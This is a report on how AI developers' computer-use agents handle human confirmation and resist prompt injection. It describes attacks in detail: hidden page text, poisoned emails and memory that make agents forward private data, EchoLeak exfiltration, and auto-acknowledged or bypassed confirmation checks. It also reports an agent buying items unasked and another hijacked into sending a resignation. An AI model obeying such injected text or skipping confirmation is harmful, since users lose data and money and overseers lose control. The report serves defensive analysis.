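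The loop apparently had no confirmation step. *Claude Computer Use Demo*, a Japanese-language guide to the loop's code, lists its four tasks as communicating with the API, running the tools, keeping the message history and returning the results. In 2025, Anthropic published a simplified loop in its documentation that executes each action without a step for asking the user to confirm it. This loop stops when Claude requests no further action or after ten rounds. Anthropic says the limit protects against unexpected API charges. Ten rounds would cover only a small part of the sixty-action grocery order, so a developer would have to raise the limit.

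The reference implementation gave developers the container Anthropic recommended but left them to add human confirmation. A person could watch the agent on the web page, but the agent ran whether or not anyone was watching.

Anthropic's 2025 documentation also contains advice that is hard to reconcile. Anthropic still told developers to avoid giving the model login details, but also told them to put the username and password in the prompt if the model needed to log in, and warned that this raises the risk from prompt injection. Many developers would have had to set the first piece of advice aside, because an agent that can't sign in is of little use to someone who wants their usual groceries delivered.

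By then Anthropic provided one kind of confirmation itself. It ran classifiers on the screenshots, and if they detected a possible hidden instruction, they steered Claude to ask the user before its next action. A developer who wanted to turn this off, perhaps because no human was involved, had to contact Anthropic. The classifiers were meant to detect attacks, so an ordinary mistaken purchase would not have triggered them.

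### What has changed since

Computer use has left beta on Anthropic's own API. The current documentation, *Computer use tool*, repeats the four precautions almost word for word and still describes the loop as running without user input.

Claude can now return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the developer's program runs them in order. Anthropic warns developers whose programs ask a person for confirmation to check before each action, because a batch can complete a multistep task in one turn. If the supermarket's program checked only the first action in each reply, and Claude returned a click on the delivery slot followed by a click on "Place order", the program would pay without checking the second click.

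Anthropic restricts computer use more in at least one of its own products than in its API. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, computer use isn't available in Claude Code's non-interactive mode. A customer using the API can run the same capability overnight with nobody present.

Under this report's five possible findings, Anthropic left human confirmation to the customer in 2024 and still does. Anthropic does state this openly in its documentation, which explains what developers should build and why, but its service works the same way whether or not they read it.

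### OpenAI's safety checks

In March 2025, OpenAI gave developers access to the model behind Operator. After a closer look, Willison thought developers would have to run the sandbox themselves, as with Claude, rather than "outsource that difficult part" to OpenAI. He had first assumed they would get access to the system OpenAI had built for Operator.

Unlike Anthropic's API, OpenAI's could send the model's request for an action with a list of pending safety checks, each with a warning and a code such as "malicious_instructions". The developer's program carried out the action and sent back a screenshot along with the checks it acknowledged. If it left out the acknowledgement, the API rejected the message. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer describes such a rejection and asks how to stop the error or have the model ignore it and continue.

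OpenAI enforced the acknowledgement, but a program could supply it without a human. The reference page for OpenAI's code library, *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem*, describes the checks as acknowledged "by the developer" and doesn't mention the user. In Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide with starter code, the program acknowledges every check by default. Steel warns that developers don't want this in production, and tells them to change the setting and show the check to a human.

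The safeguard is weakened further because the program sends its acknowledgement with the screenshot taken after the action. A program that ignores a warning about the "Place order" button would click the button, take a screenshot of the receipt and only then get an error.

The checks also didn't cover every request for approval that the model generated. In another forum post, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user”*, a developer reports that a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned confirming an action with the user while the list of checks was empty. The developer couldn't find out from the documentation how to respond. OpenAI had built the screen that displayed such requests in Operator, but API customers had to notice them in the model's output and find a way to put them to someone.

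OpenAI now gives developers much more help, although it still tells them that their application is responsible for the session and the permissions. In one sample, the model looks up a parcel's details. The program permits only screenshots and left clicks on a single control, makes at most six requests and stops if a safety check appears. In another, the model fills in a visitor's badge, and the program rejects any name except "Mira". A demonstration of restaurant-style booking goes further by asking the user for approval before submitting the reservation.

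The parcel and badge samples use the kind of fixed rules that Google's security engineers recommended. These rules work because the programmer knows the page in advance. OpenAI also offers a mode in which the model only picks from a short list of actions, such as sending a message to billing, technical support or a human reviewer. A shopping agent that visits unfamiliar sites can't have such a list, so its developer needs OpenAI's more general advice, which is to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and the sending of data. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it.

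For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a method that makes user confirmation harder to add. The model writes a short program to operate the browser or desktop, which can contain many clicks. Asking the user to approve each reply is too coarse, because a payment may come partway through a script that begins by scrolling. OpenAI tells developers to apply their permission rules in the sandbox that runs the script. Its Python sample allows twenty rounds with no approval step in the loop, and developers have to write the sandbox function themselves.

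### Google's confirmation signal

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025 with a safety service. According to The Decoder, the service reviews every action the model proposes before the developer's program carries it out. It can mark an action as requiring confirmation and attach an explanation. In one example from Google, the proposed action is to click an "I'm not a robot" box, and the explanation includes a request for the user to complete the challenge.

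This largely solves the problem of the unlabelled click. If Google's service recognises which of sixty actions is the payment, it marks that action, so the developer doesn't have to find it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) names payments, access to health or financial records, sending communications and managing files as actions that need confirmation. The service also stops actions that Google's policies prohibit and blocks sites known for illegal or dangerous content. The card gives no recall figure for the confirmation signal, so developers can't tell how many payments the service misses.

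Developers can add their own rules, and Google trained the model to follow them. Under the optional sample instructions in Google's guide, the model fills in everything first and stops just before the final click, such as one that sends an email or completes a purchase. It must also get permission before downloading files or logging in to an account.

Google told developers that when the signal appeared, they "must ask the end user to confirm", and that its terms of service did not allow them to bypass such requests. The model card is slightly looser and allows confirmation from "a developer or user". Google required confirmation, whereas Anthropic had recommended it. But the program that requests confirmation runs on the developer's computer, so Google cannot directly see whether a person answered.

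Google's sample code doesn't fully support the rule. The complete agent loop in the guide carries out actions without checking for requests for confirmation. A separate piece of code further down checks for them, shows the explanation and waits for a yes or no. A developer who copied only the complete loop would have had an agent that ignored every such request.

In Google's current guide, the separate code no longer waits for an answer. It prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". Google evidently means this as a placeholder, since a comment marks where the developer should add a prompt, but if the developer leaves the code unchanged, it approves every flagged action.

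The current guide also lets developers turn off some of the safeguards. Google sorts them into seven categories, including financial transactions, communications and legal agreements, and developers can disable certain categories by name. In Google's example, an agent that archives old log files runs with the rule on changing data turned off. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, Google added a warning in June 2026 that disabling a category may not stop all confirmation requests and that applications must still handle them.

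The guide no longer states that the terms forbid bypassing confirmation. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* still ban attempts to bypass the service's protective measures, but the ban follows a sentence about features that block harmful content. It is unclear whether the ban covers bypassing confirmation for actions such as a grocery order, since a mistaken order is not obviously harmful content.

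Google partly followed its own May 2025 principle on human confirmation. It identified which actions needed confirmation and made asking for it compulsory, but left customers responsible for doing so.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Google, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the clicks | The customer's program | The customer's program | The customer's program |
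| Warning attached to a risky action | None documented | Safety check, on some actions | Confirmation signal, on some actions |
| What the customer has to do | Consider asking a human | Acknowledge the check | Ask the user |
| If the program ignores the warning | No warning to ignore | The API rejects the next message, after the action | The customer breaks Google's terms |

All three companies now also recommend running the agent on an isolated computer and limiting it to a list of approved websites, but none of them can make customers do either.

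### Agents that start by themselves

In late 2024, Microsoft previewed autonomous agents in Copilot Studio that start in response to events such as an incoming email. It added computer use as an early-access research preview in April 2025, as reported in Visual Studio Magazine's *You Can Now Apply for Early-Stage AI Agent 'Computer Use'* (2025), and later opened a public preview in the United States. Microsoft writes in *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* that computer use works best for autonomous agents that perform tasks in the background.

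This case involves more parties than the supermarket example. OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model, Microsoft runs the service, a customer's employee, whom Microsoft calls the "maker", sets up the agent, and colleagues may then use it.

Suppose a wholesaler sets up an agent to enter suppliers' invoices in its accounting system. A supplier's email arrives at 3 a.m. and starts the agent without any request from a user. Nobody is there to approve the entry, so a confirmation prompt would go unanswered until morning.

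Microsoft lets the maker of an agent name reviewers. When the model needs confirmation or more information, the reviewer receives a message in Outlook and types "Yes" or "No". If nobody replies within the time limit, Microsoft stops the run. This is a cautious default, because the task is left unfinished rather than continued without approval.

Microsoft documents two weaknesses in the review. The model determines when the agent sends a review request, so Microsoft tells customers not to rely on these requests as a "safety fail-safe". Also, a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see what the agent was doing. If the maker sets up the invoice agent and names the head of finance as reviewer, the person best able to judge the invoice may see only the email.

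### Defaults and options in Copilot Studio

Microsoft says customers enable human supervision by assigning reviewers. The maker or an administrator also chooses most of the other limits.

| Safeguard | If the maker changes nothing | What the maker or administrator can add |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and programs | The agent can operate any of them | A list of approved ones |
| Identity | The agent uses the maker's credentials | Each user's own credentials |
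| Human review | Works only while the tool has reviewers assigned | Reviewers and a time limit |
| Records | Screenshots and messages in the agent's history, for its owner | A more detailed activity panel |

Microsoft explains that the site list prevents the agent from acting on an unlisted site but not from opening it. For example, the agent could open Bing from the browser's search bar but couldn't click on anything there. The page would still be on its screen, so any hidden instructions it contained could influence the agent.

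Microsoft warns of a risk with the default credentials in a warning box. If a finance manager sets up an agent and shares it with the department, a trainee who uses it acts with the manager's access on that machine. The alternative setting avoids this by having each user sign in, but it doesn't suit an agent that starts at 3 a.m. with no user present.

Records are the exception to this pattern, since the customer gets them automatically. According to Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, Copilot Studio saves screenshots and messages in the agent's history, which only the agent's owner can see. With the three APIs, the customer's own program has to keep such a log.

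Several of the defaults are looser than Microsoft's own advice. On the page that describes them, Microsoft recommends a dedicated machine, an account with only the permissions the task needs, a short list of trusted websites and no unnecessary programs. By default, the agent can use any website, and its account has whatever permissions the maker gave it. Microsoft has made the dedicated machine easier to arrange. According to an administrators' notice republished by itelio, Microsoft began a preview in September 2025 of a browser hosted on its own servers and enabled it by default.

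Microsoft's sample instructions are also hard to reconcile with its cautions. In its FAQ, Microsoft wrote that the tool wasn't designed for financial transactions or high-risk situations, and gave success rates of over 80% for tasks on websites and around 35% for desktop programs. Yet its sample for processing invoices ends with an instruction to submit the form, "no confirmation needed", and its tips on writing instructions include the sentence "No need to ask for permission."

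The sample submits an invoice form on a demonstration website and makes no payment, but a business that adapts it to a real accounting system could end up paying whatever amount the agent typed. At a success rate of 80%, an agent that handles 100 invoices a day would fail on about 20. Many of those failures would presumably be harmless, because the agent gets stuck and stops. A wrong amount on a submitted form is harder to spot, and the sample omits the confirmation step that might have caught it.

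Microsoft therefore left customers to apply most of these safeguards and told them how to do it. The launch came too early to be judged by Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, but the page that describes the loose defaults also gives advice that those defaults don't meet.

### Should customers have to do this work?

One objection is that model developers sell a capability they know to be unreliable and leave the hardest part of making it safe to their customers. The developers also know more about the model's failures than their customers do. A small firm building its first agent is unlikely to test its confirmations as thoroughly as OpenAI tested Operator's. If a thousand customers each write their own confirmation step, some will write it badly, and others will remove the warnings, as the developer on OpenAI's forum wanted to do. A shopper using the finished agent can't tell whether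 the customer who built it did either.

The best argument for leaving safeguards to the deployer is that the deployer knows the setting. A click on "Place order" spends money in a supermarket's real shop but does nothing in its test copy, and the two may look identical in a screenshot. Anthropic suggested automated software testing as an early use of its tool. A tester who runs a thousand dummy orders overnight on an isolated machine would gain nothing from being asked to confirm each one. The supermarket can also do things that Anthropic can't, such as having its payment system hold any order above £200 until the shopper approves it. That rule would work even if the model produced no confirmation prompt. Shavit and colleagues assigned testing to the deployer or the user for a similar reason.

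This is a good reason to let customers change the safeguards, but a much weaker reason to start them with none. The deployer's knowledge protects nobody until the deployer uses it, and a programmer who has just copied a sample loop hasn't used it yet. Google's safety categories and Anthropic's classifiers for hidden instructions apply until a customer turns them off, so the tester can still have an agent that doesn't stop. Copilot Studio, by contrast, allows access to every website until a customer restricts it, and a sample loop with no confirmation prompt leaves the programmer to add one. Turning off an unwanted prompt takes the tester a line of code or a message to the developer. If the prompt was never there, the person harmed may be a shopper who has never heard of the documentation that recommended it.

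## How were the agents protected from hostile web pages and emails?

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a pancake recipe. The owner of one recipe site has added text, hidden from human visitors, that tells AI assistants to call the recipe the best in the world. An agent that reads this text may repeat the praise as its own judgement. This is a harmless prompt injection. A hostile one works the same way but asks for something that hurts the user, such as a copy of their private emails.

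Díaz and colleagues explain that hostile text on a page can take over an agent because current models do not rigorously separate the user's request from the page's content. They add that planning again after each step increases the risk, since each round gives the text another opportunity to take over.

Operator's defences went beyond OpenAI's seven practices, which did not cover hijacking. Shavit and colleagues did warn, however, that a prompt injection that hijacks an agent might also hijack the AI system monitoring it, because both read the same text.

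### Operator's model and its monitor

OpenAI trained Operator's model to resist hidden instructions and tested it on 31 scenarios. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with written instructions as the only mitigation, and 23%, or about seven scenarios, in its final version. OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand and considered only one of them truly concerning.

OpenAI chose these scenarios because older versions of the model had failed them at some point, so the 23% is not the chance that a given hostile page would take over Operator. The set left out attacks that had never worked, which raises the rate, but also attacks that nobody had tried yet.

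In OpenAI's example of a successful defence, a user asks Operator to check their email. Operator reports an email "from you" linking to a survey that the user supposedly wanted it to complete, and asks whether to go ahead. Operator apparently still treated the request as coming from its user, and prevented harm only by asking before it acted.

OpenAI also built a monitor, a separate AI model that checks the screen while Operator works and pauses the task if it detects a possible prompt injection. In a test on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, the monitor caught 99%, missing one borderline example that did not fool Operator. In the same test, 90% of its alarms were genuine.

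The monitor also raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34% per screen. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause is about 29% over 100 screens (1 − 0.9966^100) and about 18% for the sixty-action grocery order, with one screen per action. But false alarms probably cluster on certain websites, so some users would see many and others none.

The monitor's precision would be lower than 90% in everyday browsing if attacks are rare there. If one screen in 10,000 were hostile, then over a million screens the monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 hostile ones and raise about 3,360 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 35 would be genuine. Users who see that many false alarms may well dismiss the genuine ones too.

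OpenAI could update the monitor quickly. After testers found new attacks in one red-teaming session, the company raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. That speed is valuable, but the monitor had apparently been missing about a fifth of the attacks until then, and criminals who found them first would not have reported them.

When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, susceptibility on the same scenarios fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the "primary layer of defense". Confirmation prompts and watch mode remained as further protections.

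US government testers later got past the defences of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, they found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which under certain circumstances could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

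### Claude for Chrome

When Anthropic announced its browser extension in August 2025, it reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new mitigations, and 11.2% succeeded with them. Anthropic ran all these tests in the experimental autonomous mode, so the figures don't account for attacks that a user might have stopped at a confirmation prompt.

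The mitigations included better standing instructions, blocks on risky categories of website and early versions of classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. Anthropic also tested four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as attacks through form fields that humans can't see or through the text in a tab's title. The mitigations lowered the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

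Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection was a good idea. His view is supported by the fact that attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has an 11.2% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 70% chance of at least one success. However, Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 users, advised them to avoid sites with sensitive data and did not recommend autonomous mode.

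By November, Anthropic had built a tougher test in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic used it to compare the safeguards from the August launch with improved ones on four models.

| Model | No safeguards | Launch safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
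| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In August, the launch safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate. Against the new attacker, they lowered it by less than a quarter on every model, and by only about 5% on Opus 4.5. Safeguards that work against the attacks their builders had in mind can evidently be much less effective against others. The improved safeguards cut the rate by at least 80% on every model, a larger effect than the difference between the best and worst models in the table.

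Anthropic trained its models on simulated web pages containing prompt injections and rewarded them for refusing to follow the injected instructions. It also improved the classifiers that scan all untrusted content before the model acts on it. Anthropic then opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers, while warning that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded.

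### Can anyone solve the problem?

Soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in an online document could change what the browser's agent did (Fortune, 2025). In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company itself searched for such weaknesses.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent with prompt injections. The model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act after reading it. The model revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its model will find weaknesses before they do.

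In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates for the attacks from before or after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much safer Atlas had become.

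OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison is partly reasonable, since people still use email even though some fall for fraud. But copies of an agent differ less than people do in what fools them, because they all run on the same model. An attacker who finds wording that works on one copy can try it on the rest until the company responds.

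OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. A request to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes an attack easier, because almost any instruction in an email then looks like part of the task.

By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage from attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. In one 2025 case, outside researchers disguised an attack as an ordinary email about a company reorganisation, and it worked half the time when tested with one particular user request. OpenAI writes that filters meant to separate hostile text from ordinary text usually miss such fully developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

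This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's confidence in Operator's monitor, which was a similar filter. The monitor's 99% recall was measured on attacks that OpenAI's testers had already found, and a later attack written to look like office correspondence might have got past it more often.

OpenAI's newer approach assumes that some attacks will fool the agent and limits the harm they can do, much as an employer caps the refunds a customer service worker can issue because some customers will lie. For ChatGPT, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which checks whether a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request. Even if an attacker fools the model, the information should not leave without the user's knowledge.

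### Google's fixed rules and Chrome's design

Díaz and colleagues, security engineers at Google, argued in May 2025 for limiting the damage an attack can do. They combine two layers of defense because each fails in a different way.

The fixed layer is ordinary software that intercepts every action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In the paper's example, the software blocks any purchase above $500 and requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. Such rules hold regardless of what a web page contains, but they take little account of context. For example, if an agent reads a document and then sends an email, a simple rule cannot distinguish sending a summary the user wanted from leaking the document to a stranger.

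The other layer uses AI models, which can take context into account. Google trains the main model on examples of attacks and adds smaller models that look for signs of an attack. Díaz and colleagues concede that a new attack can still fool these models.

Chrome's agent, which Parker described in December 2025, applies both ideas. Suppose a user asks it to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at a supermarket, and a hostile page on the recipe site tells the agent to open the user's webmail and copy out a message. The agent would meet several obstacles:

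- A classifier checks each page for injections while the main model is planning, and can prevent actions based on hostile content.
- A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. The webmail site is not, so Chrome should refuse to open it.
- The User Alignment Critic should veto the step as unrelated to the user's goal.
- If the agent tries to send information out by writing it into a web address, a fixed check allows only known, public addresses.

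Keeping the page's text away from the critic and the gating function addresses a problem Shavit and colleagues raised in 2023, that an injection might hijack the monitor too. But it also makes some manipulation harder for the critic to detect. If a fake review persuades the main model to pick an overpriced brand of flour, the critic receives only a proposal to add flour to the basket, which is what the user asked for.

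The list of relevant sites also can't protect the agent when the hostile text is on a site the agent needs. For example, a user who wants help with their email must give the agent access to their mailbox, and any stranger can send a message there.

In the full design, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The recipe site would be on the first list and the supermarket on the second. Google initially released a simpler version that keeps only the second list. The agent could presumably type on any site it was allowed to read, including the hostile one, where a form might collect what the agent typed.

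Google followed its own advice closely in this design, but it has not shown how well the design works. Parker explains that Google continuously attacks the agent with automated tests and uses the success rate to guide its engineers. Google has not published that rate. It also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for reporting serious flaws.

Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, presents the same design to business customers and again gives no rate. He writes that if someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection, the critic vetoes the action "instantly". Parker is more careful and acknowledges that Chrome's classifier cannot flag everything.

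### Poisoned memory and EchoLeak

The attacks described so far do their damage while the agent is working on a task. Microsoft's red team studied a longer-lasting attack on an assistant's memory, the store of facts and preferences that many assistants keep and consult in later tasks. If an assistant saves a hostile instruction there, the attack can continue long after the user has deleted the email that carried it.

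Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* describes a test of an email assistant that the team built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as an experiment, not as a Microsoft product. The assistant could answer an email, ignore it or notify the user, and it decided for itself what to remember. The testers sent it one email that mixed an ordinary question with an instruction to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 normal emails, ten of which concerned code.

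The assistant forwarded material from four of the ten. In the other six cases, the attack failed only because the assistant did not check its memory before replying. The attack's success rate rose above 80% when the testers told the assistant to check its memory before every reply, an instruction a careful designer might include anyway to improve the answers. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

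Four successes in only ten relevant emails are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%. How the attack worked matters more than its exact success rate. Microsoft recommended requiring outside approval before an assistant saves anything to memory, and having software check each memory for relevance before the assistant acts on it.

Microsoft has since faced memory attacks on its own products. Microsoft (2026) describes protections against manipulation of an assistant's memory, along with records that show administrators when a memory changes. It based the account on cases outside researchers had reported.

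In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an attacker only had to send an email. Without the victim clicking on anything, Copilot could treat text in the email as an instruction, retrieve other information from the company's files and place it in a web request that the attacker could read.

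Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers. A takeover mode would not have helped, because Copilot did not click through websites as Operator did. The attack required hostile text, access to private information and a way to send that information out, so removing any one of these would have stopped it.

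Researchers reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT's deep research feature in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. A hostile email could make the feature search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the leak.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

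The companies measured different things, so the figures of 11.2% for Claude for Chrome and 23% for Operator do not mean that Claude for Chrome was twice as safe.

| Test | Attacks | Defences included | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that older versions had failed | The trained model, without the monitor | 23% |
| Microsoft's test assistant, April 2025 | One poisoned email, then ten emails about code | None | 40%, later over 80% |
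| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Model and safeguards, without confirmations | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Model and improved safeguards | 1.4% |

Operator's 23% does not account for the monitor, its main defence. If the monitor had caught 99% of the attacks that fooled the model, only about 0.2% of all attacks would have succeeded (0.23 × 0.01). But this estimate is no more reliable than the 23%, because OpenAI tested the monitor on a different set of attacks, and the attacks that fool the model may also be the hardest to detect.

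The companies also counted successful attacks differently. OpenAI included cases that it did not consider a real concern. In November, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, which excludes those on pages it never opened. A success rate is also a poor guide to severity, since getting an agent to open an unwanted survey and getting it to forward a confidential contract each count as one success.

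Even when a company repeats its own test, a drop in the attack success rate can be misleading. If engineers have trained the model on known attacks, it may have become harder to fool in general, or it may only have learned to recognise those attacks.

### The 2026 tests

Anthropic's 2026 figures show how much attack success rates depend on the test. By mid-2026, no attacks succeeded against its newest models on the evaluation it had first developed for the Chrome pilot, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired it. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had succeeded 1.4% of the time on the old test in November 2025, with the improved safeguards. On the new test, they succeeded 16.7% of the time, with the strongest safeguards available that November. Anthropic had also changed its grading and let the model reason at greater length,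 but the harder attacks are the most likely reason for the increase.

| Model on the 2026 test | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 safeguards) |
| Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (2026 safeguards) |

The 2026 safeguards include probes, which scan content for injections and warn Claude about them, and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. Attacks on Fable 5 had a success rate of 0.3%, and Anthropic confirmed by hand that the successful ones all involved low-severity scenarios. These results apply to the default mode of Claude in Chrome, not to the mode without any check.

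These are the best published results for any of the products compared here, and they show a large improvement on the same set of attacks. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the safeguards it had at launch in August 2025 also looked much more effective until it built a stronger attacker.

Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. After a year of attacking finished systems, Microsoft's red team reported in June that injections in outside content were still the most reliable way in, and that testers often combined them with memory poisoning. The same month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, wrote in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that developers had "ongoing work to do" on both kinds of attack.

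A score of zero also has a margin of error. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker who sent 10,000 emails of the same kind to the agent's users could expect up to about 30 to work.

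## Which recommendations are hard to find in the products?

A shopper notices if an agent pays without asking, but can't see whether the developer tested it on grocery orders or whether the supermarket knows that software is placing the order. To check safeguards like these, outsiders mostly depend on what the developer publishes.

### What the AI Agent Index covers

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented what the developers of 30 agents had made public by 31 December 2025. They chose the 30 from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could act with little supervision and didn't require users to program. Each product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer.

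Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, on topics from price to stop buttons. They read documentation, websites and papers and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved.

The 30 include ChatGPT agent, Atlas, Claude, Claude Code, Gemini and the agents that businesses build in Copilot Studio. Staufer and colleagues considered Project Mariner but left it out. Operator, which OpenAI had retired by then, is also missing.

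Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation, the risks tested, internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields.

They also rated each agent's autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 3, the agent takes the initiative and consults the user. At level 4, it involves the user only when it runs into a problem, and at level 5 the user can only observe.

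| Type of product | Agents | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platform | 13 | 1 to 2 during set-up, 3 to 5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The products that typically need the least user involvement therefore have the most gaps in their safety documentation. This may be partly because the large AI companies publish the most about safety, and several of their agents count as chat products. The product types also overlap. Staufer and colleagues class ChatGPT agent as a chat product, at levels 2 to 4, although it operates a browser much as Atlas does.

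Stop controls are easier to find. Twenty of the 30 agents, including ChatGPT agent, Claude Code and Copilot's agents, have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously have none, and some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once.

### Testing the whole agent

Shavit and colleagues ask the deployer or user, in their first practice, to test whether an agent suits its task. One method is to test each part of the job separately. An early OpenAI customer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service, wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If there are too many parts to test, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk ones such as payments.

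An agent can pass each of these tests and still fail at the whole task. Operator might have passed separate tests of searching, filling a basket and paying, but it bought eggs when Fowler had only asked for a price. Shavit and colleagues concluded that there were few better options than running the agent from start to finish in conditions as close as possible to real use.

OpenAI came closest to this with Operator, which it ran on 100 prompts resembling ordinary errands. For ChatGPT agent, the Index lists a much wider set of tests. OpenAI checked for made-up facts, social bias, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also tested whether the agent could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how well it could reproduce AI research. These tests matter for deciding whether to release a powerful model, but they reveal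 little about how reliably the agent handles everyday tasks such as ordering groceries.

For Claude Code, the Index cites the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code can use. That card has a section on agent misuse and reports an outside benchmark of attacks on tool-using models. Anthropic tested auto mode and its Chrome extension as working products, but mainly to see whether they would stop dangerous actions or resist hostile text. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use describes a model that customers build into their own agents, so the card can't cover the finished agents.

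According to the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents*, Microsoft tested Microsoft 365 Copilot for jailbreaks, harmful content and statements the source material didn't support. If a wholesaler later sets up an invoice agent in Copilot Studio, that agent is a different system, with its own instructions, permissions and accounting software. The wholesaler can treat Microsoft's published success rates for computer use as a warning, but they don't measure its own agent.

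Leaving that test to the wholesaler is consistent with the 2023 paper. But Staufer and colleagues point out that neither side sees the whole system. The platform can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and customers can't inspect the model. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

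OpenAI partly followed this practice. It tested the whole of Operator, but only on a small number of tasks. Google and Microsoft left much of the work to the businesses that build agents with their tools. The companies may also have run tests they have not published.

### Records of actions and reasoning

Shavit and colleagues wanted users to be able to see what an agent did and why. Current models can write out their reasoning as they work, which may let a user spot a misunderstanding of the task before the agent acts. Displaying everything it reads can also help a user notice when someone else is trying to manipulate the agent.

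Ten of the 30 agents in the Index show their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions. Another six show summarised reasoning but no detailed record of the tools they used. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

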